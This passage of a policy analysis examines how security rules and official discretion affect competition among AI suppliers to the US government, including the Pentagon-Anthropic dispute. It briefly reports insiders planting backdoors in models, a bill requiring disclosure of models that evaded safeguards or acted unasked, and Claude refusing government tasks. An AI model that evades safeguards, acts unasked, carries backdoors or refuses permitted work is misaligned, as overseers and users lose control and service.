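Other figures for Anthropic suggest the same thing. No customer accounted for more than a tenth of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The Congressional Research Service found only one contract with the company in the government's public spending database, a State Department award of $18,960. Sales through Palantir or a cloud host would not appear there as contracts with Anthropic, so the database understates government use of Claude. But Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the administration moved to exclude it in February, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. The company says the government's actions are harming it irreparably, which could be true if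 they deter investors or private customers.

These figures weaken Dubach's argument that developers need the government's steady income, because private investors can provide far more. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62 billion before fees, at least 280 times the Pentagon's ceiling. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

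But Anthropic is a successful developer, and a younger one might need the government more. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was only $41 million, so a $200 million contract that year would have been worth almost five times its annual sales. A contract that large might have decided whether a less fortunate company survived. Government purchases have helped young companies in this way before.

### How the military bought early chips

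The best-known example is the semiconductor industry. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947, and the armed forces wanted it for radar, missiles and computers. Mowery (2011) tells the history in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, taking many of his figures from a 1971 study by the economist John Tilton.

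The US military's research money went mostly to established electronics companies. In 1959, new firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts, but they made 63 percent of the industry's sales. The military helped new firms through procurement, by giving large orders to companies with little or no record of supplying it. Western European defence ministries, by contrast, mostly used their established suppliers.

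Texas Instruments developed the integrated circuit in 1958, largely with its own money. Mowery thinks the prospect of a big military order worked much like a prize. According to the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, the Air Force then paid the company to produce the circuits at scale. In 1962 governments bought all $4 million worth of integrated circuits that US firms shipped, evidently at prices private buyers would not pay.

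As private buyers entered the market, the government's share fell to 55 percent of a $79 million market in 1965 and 10 percent of a $2.1 billion market in 1978. Even so, the government spent about fifty times as much in 1978 as in 1962. Its early orders had helped make the circuits cheap enough for private buyers. Tilton found that production costs fell by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubled.

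That learning could also have locked in the first supplier. If the same rate held for a single firm, one that had made ten times as many circuits as a newcomer would have costs 52 to 69 percent lower. The military worked against this by requiring each supplier to develop a second source, another American producer that could make an identical part. Its purpose was to keep a production problem or a bankruptcy from delaying a weapon designed around one company's chip. To comply, firms exchanged designs and taught one another enough about their manufacturing to get the same result. A rival could thus gain knowledge that it would otherwise have had to learn through its own production.

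### How well the comparison holds

Entering the chip business was much cheaper than training a frontier model is today. In 1952, companies paid a $25,000 licensing fee (roughly $300,000 in today's money) to attend a Bell Labs symposium on making transistors. They still had to build factories, but even a large multiple of that fee would be far below $2 billion.

The fee was low partly because of antitrust law. The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1949, and under the 1956 settlement the company licensed its semiconductor patents to any applicant at nominal rates. Procurement was therefore not the only reason new firms entered the market.

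US government orders helped newcomers in chips, but in the same decade they strengthened an incumbent in computers. By 1954, established makers of office equipment and consumer electronics led the American computer industry. IBM supplied more than fifty large computers for an air-defence network, and an expected sale of 50 machines to the government helped persuade it to put its 650 model into full production. The 650 became the best-selling computer of the 1950s, and IBM increasingly dominated commercial sales. Mowery attributes this partly to IBM's long experience of making and selling office machines. Frontier AI may be closer to computers than to chips, because it has large established cloud companies.

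Governments also had more influence when they were the main customer. In 1980, when the government's share of the chip market was already small, the Pentagon started a programme to develop faster military chips. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years, but the programme took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Buying even half of Anthropic's output at the third-quarter rate would cost a government $34 billion a year, 170 times the 2025 ceiling.

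The precedent is more promising for application firms, where small sums could make a difference. In the earlier example, compliance costs reduced the number of application firms from nine to six. The government could pay those costs for all nine for $18 million, about 2 percent of the combined ceiling of the four 2025 contracts. It could also place early orders with firms that have no track record, as it did with Texas Instruments and later, more slowly, with SpaceX for military launches.

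Second sourcing is harder to apply to AI. Two companies could make the same chip from the same design, but separately trained models will give different answers to the same question. A true second source would need the developer's model weights, the numbers that training produces, and those are most of what the developer has to sell.

A weaker rule might be enough. An agency could require that its software work with at least two developers' models, as the Maven Smart System already does. This would make it cheaper to change supplier, though not to train a model. If the rule cut the $6 million switching cost in the previous section's example to $1.5 million, a rival could win with a discount of $500,000 a year instead of $2 million. However, the agency would have to pay to test and approve a second model, and it would have one more system to protect from spies.

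## The case for strict security even with fewer suppliers

An agency that uses two companies' models has two companies to protect from spies. In October 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, warned the Pentagon and the White House budget office that insider threats at AI companies were becoming "a direct risk to military operations", according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Banks asked for closer oversight, not for fewer suppliers, but if strong security is expensive, a government that requires it may have to accept fewer suppliers as well.

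### What a spy or an insider could take

A frontier developer's most valuable secret is usually its model weights. A thief who copies them can run a model that may have cost billions of dollars to develop, and can do so without the developer's restrictions. Banks also warned that an employee with enough access could reveal how the armed forces use a model, or plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets an enemy compromise a defence system. A backdoor may be harder to notice than a theft.

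His example was a former Google engineer convicted in January of economic espionage for taking confidential information about Google's AI technology to benefit businesses in China. Google is one of the world's richest companies, so the case is not evidence that small suppliers are less secure. The letter identified no new espionage at the military's AI suppliers.

The techniques that make models better are harder to guard than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such techniques. An engineer can pass some of them on from memory in a short conversation, and a secure data centre does little to prevent that.

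Existing entry requirements deal with only part of this. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) points out that agencies can use leading models through approved cloud services even if the developers do not apply the full set of security controls where they build the models. The copy that a department uses may therefore be better protected than the original. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do too little to protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

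### RAND's five security levels

The usual way to describe how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

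| Security level (SL) | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

SL5 is much stricter than ordinary corporate security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers it is meant to defend against as having state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most AI labs were at about SL2 or SL3.

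RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes one design for SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a system behaves as intended. RAND thinks such a data centre could be built today with proven technology. But the design is for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Protecting a model during training is probably harder, because researchers need to examine and change it constantly. Thiergart and colleagues call for standards that take into account the productivity researchers lose to security restrictions.

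Public estimates of what SL5 would cost are hard to find, so any estimate of its effect on competition depends on assumptions. Suppose it costs every frontier developer a flat $1 billion. In the free-entry model from the earlier sections, where n is the number of firms, that would reduce n + 1 by 18 percent if other fixed costs were $2 billion, but by only about 1 percent if they were $38 billion, the price of a typical one-gigawatt data centre. If the cost instead rose in proportion to a developer's computing power, smaller developers would be at less of a disadvantage. Either way, SL5 could affect competition far more than the $50 million of compliance costs in the sceptics' example, which made little difference.

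Mitch and colleagues sketch a federal authorization programme that would require the equivalent of SL5 for models handling Secret or Top Secret data. If the speaker's guess is still right, most developers would be at least two levels short, and the government might at first have no eligible supplier. A developer can also decline government work if the requirements are too strict, as Mitch and colleagues warn, and its weights would then be no safer than before.

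The levels matter less for developers that publish their weights, as some of the Pentagon's suppliers do, because anyone can download those models without stealing them. Those suppliers still have to protect the copy that the armed forces use from tampering and keep its purpose secret.

### Why one weak supplier can matter to all

Mitch and colleagues found that industries often adopted common security rules because one careless company could harm the rest. In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The industry responded with voluntary standards, but some companies did not fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress authorized penalties. Governments made a similar argument when they excluded some foreign equipment from telephone networks.

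AI suppliers are less closely connected than power companies, and a spy who steals one developer's weights does not get the others'. But several suppliers may know about the same military operation or run software on the same classified network. Their models may also be so similar that a foreign government would gain almost as much from stealing any one of them.

Suppose n suppliers hold equally damaging secrets, and each has a probability p of losing them in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

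1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of suppliers | Chance of theft at each | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5% | 37.0% |
| 4 | 5% | 18.5% |
| 9 | 1% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 1% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |

If eight suppliers each had a 1 percent chance and the ninth had a 20 percent chance, the combined chance would be about 26 percent. Most of the danger would come from the ninth, so there would be a good case for requiring that supplier to improve or dropping it.

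This gives a rough way to weigh security against competition. In the licence market from the earlier sections, higher fixed costs cut the number of suppliers from nine to four and reduced the total gain to buyers and sellers by $136 million. Suppose the extra spending also cut each supplier's annual chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent. The chance of at least one theft in a year would fall by 33 percentage points, so the stricter rules would be worthwhile if a theft did more than about $412 million of damage. These probabilities are invented, but the theft of a frontier model or a war plan could easily do that much harm.

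However, the rules are worthwhile because they improve security, not because they reduce the number of suppliers. Better security would cut the chance of a theft from 37 percent to 8.6 percent with all nine suppliers, and to 3.9 percent with four. Going from nine suppliers to four without improving security would only bring it down to 18.5 percent. If someone finds a cheaper way to provide the same protection, the government can get most of the benefit and keep its suppliers.

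### How security rules affect small firms

Mitch and colleagues studied how security rules work in practice by comparing American compliance regimes for industries including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. They also looked at the rules for cloud providers and for contractors that hold classified information. Between January and March 2025 they interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few worked at AI labs at the time.

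The study reports that many businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the rules for classified information and defence cybersecurity a significant barrier to federal contracting. Small firms often have no security team, and they have to keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training after they qualify. Some give up defence work or never seek it. The study bases these claims on sources that include a magazine article, a law firm and an industry association's task force. It does not measure the costs or count the firms that stayed away, so it is better evidence that small firms complain about the rules than of how many firms the rules exclude.

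Flexible rules are not always easier for small firms. Under the US health-privacy law, organizations assess their own risks and choose suitable safeguards, which small health-care providers struggled to do because they lacked the expertise. By contrast, one security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for classified work were easier to understand and follow because they left little room for doubt. A small firm may therefore prefer detailed instructions to designing its own security plan.

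Letting companies certify themselves is the cheapest form of review, but it has a poor record. The Pentagon used to accept contractors' own statements that they met its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that some did not consistently use basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Many contractors now need an independent assessment.

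Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to tell which regimes protect best, so their study does not show how much security a government gains for a given loss of competition. They observe that oversight is harder when there are more organizations. The health-privacy law covers more than a million of them, and at one point the responsible office had only 60 investigators. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, so officials could inspect each one closely.

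### The case for a single developer

If a few developers are easier to inspect than many, one might be easier still. The United States or a group of allies could put its best researchers and chips into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The government would have one workforce to vet and one set of buildings to guard, and developers would no longer be tempted to neglect security to keep up with rivals. In the table, going from four well-protected suppliers to one reduces the chance of a theft from 3.9 percent to 1 percent.

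That calculation assumes that a single project would be no more attractive to spies than each of the four companies, but a foreign intelligence service could turn all its hackers and recruiters on the one target. A single project has the advantage only to the extent that the companies hold the same secrets. If each company holds a separate quarter of what a spy wants, each theft does a quarter of the damage, and the expected loss is the same as with one project that holds everything.

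Concentrating frontier AI development in one national project does not by itself make it secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is based on a year of research into how the United States could set up such a project and how it might fail. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special-forces operators, former state hackers and AI executives, and reports severe vulnerabilities in how developers protect and manage frontier AI. A national project that took over those developers' staff and data centres would presumably have many of the same vulnerabilities.

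The main objection is that having fewer suppliers concentrates power. Forethought, a research organization, has examined whether there should be a single Western AGI project, and much of the debate is about who would control it. The people in charge could decide who gets to use the most capable AI and for what. If government officials ran the project, their critics couldn't get the same technology from a rival developer, and if company executives ran it, the government would have no other supplier when it disagreed with them.

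A single project also leaves no substitute if its model has a serious flaw or its data centres fail. When the administration excluded Anthropic, it could still turn to other frontier developers. A single supplier can charge more, too. In the licence market with fixed costs of $64 million, agencies gain $512 million when there are four suppliers, but only $200 million when there is one. The total gain to buyers and sellers is slightly higher with one supplier, because the fixed cost is paid only once, but the supplier keeps most of that gain. A publicly owned project could charge less, but agencies would have no competitor to compare it with.

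These objections are strongest against having a single developer and weaker against having four suppliers instead of nine. Someone can therefore accept the case for strict security without wanting a national project.

### Sharing rooms and reviews

Small firms could split the cost of this protection by sharing classified workspaces. An outside company would run accredited rooms and networks and rent space in them to small businesses and universities. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a five-year Pentagon pilot programme to make this easier, and expects it to cost the government nothing because private firms already want to provide the space.

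In the earlier example, $2 million in compliance costs reduced the number of application firms from nine to six. If sharing a secure room cut that cost to $400,000, the market could support eight. The room's operator could also afford full-time security staff, so the room might be safer than one a small firm ran itself. But one corrupt employee of the operator could expose several companies at once.

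The proposal would not change the sponsorship rule, so it would mostly help firms that already have a facility clearance or a classified contract. An office with a secure network also would not give a frontier developer enough computing power. To get enough, several developers would have to share something like RAND's secure data centre and trust whoever ran it.

Agencies could also accept one another's reviews more often. The government now accredits classified facilities for particular customers and contracts, so a company with a suitable room may still need approval to use it for another agency. Agencies can sign co-use agreements to share a room, and the federation wants the Pentagon to approve these faster. FedRAMP has already moved toward shared reviews for unclassified cloud services.

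When agencies accept each other's security reviews, a company saves nothing on its first contract but spends less on review for each later one. Suppose a full review costs $300,000 and checking another agency's paperwork costs $50,000. A company serving five agencies would pay $500,000 instead of $1.5 million. But one careless review could then let an unsafe supplier into all five agencies.

Both ideas have been slow to spread. Congress expressed support for shared workspaces in defence and intelligence legislation for fiscal years 2018 and 2022, but the federation has seen little measurable progress since. Agencies may have good reason to be cautious, because an official who accepts someone else's review may get the blame if it proves wrong.

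IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. A newcomer building its first data centre could therefore spend less on security than an incumbent that has to refit several existing ones, though this would help only newcomers that can afford to build one.

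### Size thresholds and Senate bill S. 5601

Congress could also apply the strictest rules only to the largest suppliers. Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, took this approach in S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which has not become law. They introduced the bill on September 29, and it was before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

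The bill would cover a company only if it had, or was seeking, Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The company would also need either to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development, counting its affiliates, in the three years before the contract, or to use a model from a company that had.

A bipartisan Senate bill would require covered companies to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access to their models and prevent theft. They would submit this information with each bid and certify it again at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights. They would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

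The bill mainly requires companies to report, so complying should cost much less than reaching SL5. The Pentagon would learn from the reports which suppliers had weak security, but companies could meet the reporting rules without reaching any particular security level. The bill also calls for voluntary guidance on insider threats.

The $100 million threshold would exempt most small firms, including the start-up in Virginia when it wins its first contracts. But the condition about using another company's model could cover it later. Suppose it stops training its own model, builds its service on OpenAI's instead, and bids for a five-year contract worth $100 million. That is $20 million a year, enough to pay about 80 people if each costs $250,000. The company would then be covered because OpenAI had spent $1 billion, even though it had never spent that much itself. It would also have to report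 when it bid, before it knew whether it would earn any of the money.

A small company that uses OpenAI's model would have trouble answering some of the questions. Only OpenAI would know who could access the weights or whether someone had tried to steal them, and it might have little reason to tell a small customer. A large contractor would have more bargaining power. The Pentagon could avoid the problem by accepting a report from the model's developer instead of one from each company that uses the model. The regulations would also need to specify whether the $100 million refers to a contract's ceiling or to what the Pentagon spends.

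The same condition could slightly help smaller developers. A contractor would avoid the reporting duties if both it and the developer of the model it used were below the $1 billion threshold for research spending. The saving would be small compared with a $100 million contract, so it probably would not persuade a contractor to choose a worse model.

Size thresholds can weaken security because a small contract can involve important secrets. A firm with a $5 million contract for targeting software might know more about military operations than one that sells $200 million worth of office assistants. Other proposals in the U.S. Congress have no such threshold. S. 4656 includes in its definition of a covered contractor any company that provides a frontier model to the Defense Department under a covered contract. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would have the Pentagon write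 guidance for AI contractors of every size, but they would not have to follow it.

Mitch and colleagues suggest basing some requirements on the computing power used to train a model. In their example of a mandatory regime, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would need defences against foreign states and regular audits. Developers below 10²³ could certify themselves. This would put the heaviest duties on the companies with the most valuable weights and spare a small firm that only builds on someone else's model. But computing power would be a poor guide to who holds military secrets, because a company can train a small model on highly classified data. Rules to protect those secrets would have to depend on what the company knows and who could be harmed if that information got out.

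## The case that official discretion is the greater barrier: the Anthropic dispute

Some people think that official discretion is a greater barrier than any clearance or certificate. A company can work out what a spending threshold like the one in S. 5601 will require of it, but it cannot estimate the chance that an official will one day bar it by name. It also cannot buy official favour in the way it can pay for compliance.

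Anthropic has made this argument in court, complaining in October 2026 that a ruling had given the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In a letter that the Congressional Research Service cites, former defence officials, academics and technology-policy leaders reportedly told congressional committees that this was "not a marketplace any serious entrepreneur or investor can build around."

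The risk of exclusion can be expressed as a compliance cost. Suppose a contract would earn a start-up $10 million a year for five years, but each year there is a 10 percent chance that the government permanently bars the company before it collects that year's money. Its expected income falls from $50 million to about $36.9 million, so the risk is equivalent to about $13.1 million in extra compliance costs. If every firm in the nine-firm licence market expected to lose the same share of its income, the market would have room for only seven, ignoring the sales that survivors would pick up.

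In practice the risk varies by firm, because it depends on who is in office and what they think of the company. It can also affect an incumbent, as it did in this case.

### A supplier that had already qualified

By the start of 2026 Anthropic had met nearly all the requirements that the start-up in Virginia would face. The best account of what happened is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

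Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using, through Anthropic's partners, Claude Gov, a version for national security work. DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, three times the average that Mudd and colleagues reported in 2020. In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, and a month later Anthropic won one of the four agreements worth up to $200 million.

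Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains the department's rules on the second point, autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The rules allow them but require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." As of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in such a weapon.

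### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the department's technology chief. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

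Michael thought Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that the company did not object to that use.

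On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. This was in effect a new entry requirement for every developer. A company could meet it at almost no financial cost by giving up its own limits on use, so at this stage the dispute was more about whether a company complied than whether officials favoured it.

### The orders of February 27, 2026

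Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

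At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

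This last order was potentially the most damaging, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies that also sell to the military, including Amazon and Google. Read literally, the order would have made those companies choose between doing business with Anthropic and doing business with the Pentagon.

Civilian agencies acted before the Pentagon had finished any formal designation. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi service the same day, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

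### What the two laws allow

Hegseth used two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, came out of a 2010 debate in Congress about attacks on military technology through its suppliers. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. The exclusion must address a risk that "an adversary" could sabotage or otherwise subvert the system. The Secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

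The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of any federal agency exclude a supplier from certain technology purchases by that agency. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The agency normally has to notify the supplier and consider its response first, but it can postpone these steps in urgent cases.

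Neither law lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from dealing with a company in their private business. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, for purchases the newer law covers, contractors may have to certify that they do not use the excluded products, and report and remove any they find.

| Measure | What it prohibited | Whom it bound | Status in November 2026 |
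|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Anthropic's technology | All federal agencies | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Hegseth's order | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Every company doing business with the military | Struck down by the California court |
| § 3252 designation | Anthropic products in national security systems | The Pentagon and its contractors on those systems | Struck down by the California court |
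| § 4713 designation | Anthropic products in covered Pentagon purchases | The Pentagon and its contractors on that work | In force |

The Pentagon could also have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out. Anthropic sued in California over the first three measures but had to challenge the fourth in the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals, which hears cases under the newer law.

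### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Her main finding was that the government had punished the company for its speech. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same even without the speech.

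The government argued that it would have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even without the company's public statements, because it had acted only after Anthropic refused its terms. Judge Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic's two limits on the use of its models had been in force for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company, and nobody there had called it a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance", and Michael's memo recommending the designation cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

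That four-page memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Lin found no evidence for this. Once Claude is on a military system, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. It can only supply a new model, which the military and its cloud providers test before use. The government largely abandoned the argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

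Lin also held that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity went beyond the 2010 law, that Anthropic did not fit that law's definition of a risk, and that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand. She sided with the government on a few points, including Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. MeriTalk notes that she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

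### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the remaining designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

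On September 25 a panel voted two to one to uphold the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the law or the Constitution. According to passages from Anthropic's petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives did not matter. The majority also treated the department's procedural lapses as harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

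The government had also dropped its claim in this court that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

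Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that it did, but that was the majority's position, so the word "not" has probably dropped out.)

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but they differ sharply on how much to trust the government. Every developer trains its own models and can supply updates, so if that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Secretary could exclude almost any of them. CCIA, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

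The ruling can also be read more narrowly. Anthropic had insisted on limits that the Pentagon thought could interfere with its operations, and a developer that accepts the "any lawful use" clause gives officials less reason to exclude it. On this reading, officials still have broad power to exclude companies, but a company can mostly avoid exclusion by agreeing to the government's terms.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, and it was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings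 that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### The department's case

The best argument for the department is that an elected government, not a software supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they can rely on.

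A contractual limit on use can cause trouble even if the supplier cannot enforce it. An officer might hesitate over whether a planned use broke the contract, or the supplier might withhold its next model after a disagreement. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to refuse such terms, and Lin agreed that it could refuse them.

They also give some support to restricting contractors. If a contractor builds Claude into military software, Anthropic's limits may come with it, and the Pentagon would then be indirectly subject to limits it had refused to accept from Anthropic. But this does not justify Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, because an aircraft manufacturer that uses Claude to answer customers' emails does not give Anthropic any influence over a war.

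Michael also thinks the Pentagon made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever supplied it. He told reporters in September that the leading developer changes every month or even every week, so a military with one supplier could end up with an outdated model (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This is a good argument for having several suppliers, but not for excluding one of the best.

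### Effects on the military and its contractors

By September 10, according to Michael, about 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had moved to other models. The work on Maven had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The department missed the 180-day deadline of September 1, but it had replaced most of its use of a deeply embedded supplier in about half a year. This suggests that lock-in was weaker than Toh and Mullins feared, at least for models.

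The quality of the replacements is less clear. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, but he had led the department's side of the dispute. One official, speaking anonymously, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed this more to GenAI.mil's lack of features, such as agents and access to email, than to its models.

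If the department depended on one model, as Michael said, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for its classified work was 10,000. With three equal suppliers it would be 3,333. Excluding Anthropic may therefore have left this market less concentrated. But if the department had added three suppliers and kept Anthropic, the index would have been 2,500 with equal shares.

Some defence firms stopped using Claude after the February orders, while others waited to see what would happen. One partner whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them.

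Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that some of their members had lost contracts and others might have to redesign what they sold to the government. They also feared that what happened to Anthropic could happen to their members without any prior findings. This fear could affect competition even if the government never excludes another company, because developers may avoid investing in government work or keep quiet about how the government uses their models.

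### Effects on revenue and investment

Consumers, however, turned to Claude, which became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on February 28, the day after the orders. Some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that the company's revenue still rose to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

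This does not prove the estimate wrong, because Lin had blocked three of the four measures by the end of March. But a loss of $3 billion would be about 6 percent of the roughly $50 billion that Anthropic would earn in 2026 if its fourth quarter merely matched its third.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, less than two months after losing in the D.C. Circuit, and sold them at $83 each, above its planned range. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic was due to receive about $79.4 billion of that, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares closed the day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

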